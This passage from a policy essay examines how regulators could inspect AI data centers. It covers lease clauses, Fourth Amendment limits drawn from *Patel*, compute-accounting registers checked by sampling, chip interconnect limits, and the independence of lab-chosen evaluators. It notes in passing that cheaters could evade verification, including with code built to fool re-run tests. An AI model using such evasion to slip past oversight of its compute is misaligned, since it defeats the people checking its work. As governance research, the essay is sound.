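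If the lab doesn't agree to an inspection, a right of access has to come from a law or from the lease. A lease could require the tenant to admit an accredited inspector, much as lenders reserve the right to inspect the equipment they finance. But a cloud company competing for a tenant worth billions of dollars a year won't volunteer that clause, and it has its own reasons to protect the tenant. A law could require the clause in every lease above a certain size, so that OpenAI would face the same term whichever provider it chose.

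A license would be another way to get agreement to inspections in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating power reactors, and a company that wants to run a reactor has to accept them. AI campuses need no federal license, so this option isn't available for now.

### Hotel registers and warrants

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar demand for records in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance made hotels record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment details, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on request. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the inspection requirement because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it.

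The case is a useful guide because a hotel register resembles the records that a customer check produces. The hotel owners did not challenge the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place. The police could still get the records with an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge, as long as the hotel could object before paying a penalty. A law could therefore require Oracle to keep usage records and hand them over on a written demand, but a law letting officials enter and take them on the spot would probably be struck down.

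An exception covers "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect surprise inspections. The Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress might try to add AI campuses, and could argue that the work there is more dangerous than running a junkyard. But the Court wanted to keep the exception narrow, and AI would be a strange addition because it has almost no federal rules of its own.

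Losing the element of surprise matters less for chips than for files, because a company can't hide 6,000 racks in the week a court takes to rule, but it can delete a log in seconds. In *Patel* the Court noted that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until a judge decided. The equivalent here would be an order to preserve the records, which OpenAI and Oracle would have to obey while they contested the demand.

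### Going through the provider to reach the lab

In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) examines how the Fourth Amendment applies when the government makes a cloud company look into its customer's data. The amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government and its agents. A provider that monitors customers for its own business reasons is usually not a government agent, but one that starts reading training data only because a new law requires it probably is, and its searches would then have to be reasonable.

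Courts would next ask whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. Lu argues that a customer who encrypts its data can, like someone who locks a briefcase. But in 1979 the Supreme Court held that callers had no protected privacy in the numbers they dialed, because the phone company recorded them for business reasons. Lu expects courts to treat other information that a customer necessarily gives a company, such as the amount of compute it buys and its usage logs, the same way. The provider's ordinary records are therefore legally safer to inspect than the contents of the machines.

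The First Amendment's protection of speech creates a similar split. Courts readily uphold duties to disclose plain business facts, such as the date and size of a training run. Lu thinks they would be more skeptical of a rule that made a provider judge whether a model could do harm, because that judgment is an opinion. She thinks a rule forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would compel them to express a view about privacy that they reject.

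The encryption argument is the less certain of the two. It relies partly on a withdrawn Ninth Circuit decision that treated code as speech, and the best-known dispute, over the FBI's demand that Apple unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling. Many of the privacy cases also concern individuals' phones and emails, which are more intimate than a company's training logs, and courts have generally given businesses less protection.

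When a campus's tenant is known, much of this difficulty is avoidable. The government can send its demand to OpenAI instead of making Oracle break into OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could object, and *Patel* suggests that it must have that chance, but nobody would have to defeat any encryption. An official who didn't know who the tenant was would have to start with the provider.

A lease clause consenting to searches would also help. Courts disagree about whether users consent to a search by accepting terms of service. Lu describes one court that found consent where the terms clearly warned that the provider would assist law enforcement, but not where they mentioned it in passing. A clause negotiated by two large companies and their lawyers would leave less doubt about consent than a user's click on "I agree".

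### Two proposals for verifying what data centers do

Research on verification mostly concerns two rival states that don't trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the problem into whether the lab's declared work is what the lab claims and whether the lab has any undeclared work. The second question covers both unexplained hours at known sites and work at hidden sites.

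They then describe six largely separate ways to find out, for uses of thousands of chips over several months:

1. Security features inside the chips log what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network cables intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the declared work.
3. Sensors measure things like power draw, to test whether the declared work adds up to the total.
4. Whistleblower programs protect and reward staff who report violations.
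5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies gather information on their own.

Baker and colleagues think that each could eventually provide meaningful evidence alone, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. The last three need little new technology. The first three need substantial research, and a determined cheater could probably get around them today. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

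Scher and Thiergart start from what governments can do without new technology, using physical access to make up for technical gaps. In their "compute accounting", a data center keeps a register of everything its chips do, a verifier checks that the register is accurate, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. At Abilene the remainder would have to be very small, since the whole campus can perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a few days.

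One way to check a register is to re-run a random sample of the declared work. If a fraction f of the entries is false and an inspector re-runs n of them, the chance of hitting at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the lab using the 100,000-chip cluster hid a training run of 80 million chip-hours among the hours it reports as serving users, the false entries would be 37 percent of the total, and ten samples would catch at least one of them 99 percent of the time. If the lab mislabeled only 5 percent, 60 samples would catch at least one false entry 95 percent of the time. Checking 60 entries of 1,000 chip-hours each would take 60,000 chip-hours and cost about $316,000 at the rate Anthropic was paying SpaceX in June.

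The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem. The inspector also needs the lab's code and data, and a secure cluster to run them on. Two rival states would struggle to agree on such a cluster, but an American agency and an American lab could probably settle on one in a locked room at the lab.

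Scher and Thiergart also propose a physical limit on how fast chips can exchange data. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to train a large model across many groups. An inspector could verify the limit from the cabling and equipment without seeing any code.

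This suits a hall that a lab promises to use only for serving customers. A lab that trains at night on the chips that serve users by day would lose that flexibility and surely object. The limit would also still allow reinforcement learning, because each group could run the model's practice attempts on its own.

Both proposals were written for states, which are harder to inspect than OpenAI or Anthropic because they can hide a data center, silence witnesses and refuse a subpoena. An American lab has staff who can talk to Congress and executives whom a court can order to testify, so interviews and whistleblower protection should work better in the United States than abroad. Scher and Thiergart name domestic regulation as an area that needs its own analysis.

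### Security, cost and independence

Every outsider with access to a lab's logs could leak them, or a foreign intelligence service could target that person's laptop. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could stop criminal groups and insiders. Some labs may have improved since. Six extra people in a company of thousands add little to the risk, but a government office that held notes on every lab's campuses would be a much more attractive target. That is an argument for inspecting on the lab's premises and taking away only the conclusions.

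Nuclear inspectors work under similar limits. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can visit sensitive places while the host covers equipment unrelated to the inspection. Anthropic's rule that METR may not see model architecture works the same way. But a person familiar with the talks between labs and evaluators told Reuters, according to NDTV, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's dangers.

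Money is a minor obstacle to inspection. The Hugging Face review used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. If six resident evaluators cost $500,000 a year each, the total would be $3 million, less than 0.02 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026.

Skilled people are harder to find. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors regulators keep permanently in the largest banks, but Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against the company. Large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of accumulated procedure, he says, while six people at a lab will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He seems right about a full audit, but six people might well manage a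 narrower job, such as checking four times a year that a lab's computing is all accounted for.

Independence is the most serious of the three problems, because the labs currently choose their own inspectors. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Under American securities rules, an accounting firm with that kind of direct business relationship could not audit Anthropic's books.

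METR takes no payment from the labs for such reviews, though it accepts free computing credits, and it still depends on invitations. Wijk and colleagues write that, while drafting their report, they were aware it might discourage developers from letting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about edits and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission is direct evidence that voluntary access affects what inspectors publish.

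A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for access, required by law if necessary, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board's investigators can enter a crash site and examine related records without the airline's consent. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts, but the board writes the report.

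A similar body for AI would need a threshold for stepping in. The Hugging Face break-in would surely meet it, but a disagreement between Oracle's and OpenAI's records about one hall at Abilene would not, because no incident has occurred. Inspectors would need a separate rule to get access in such cases, probably one that lets an agency demand the records behind any usage report and send someone to the campus when the figures don't match.
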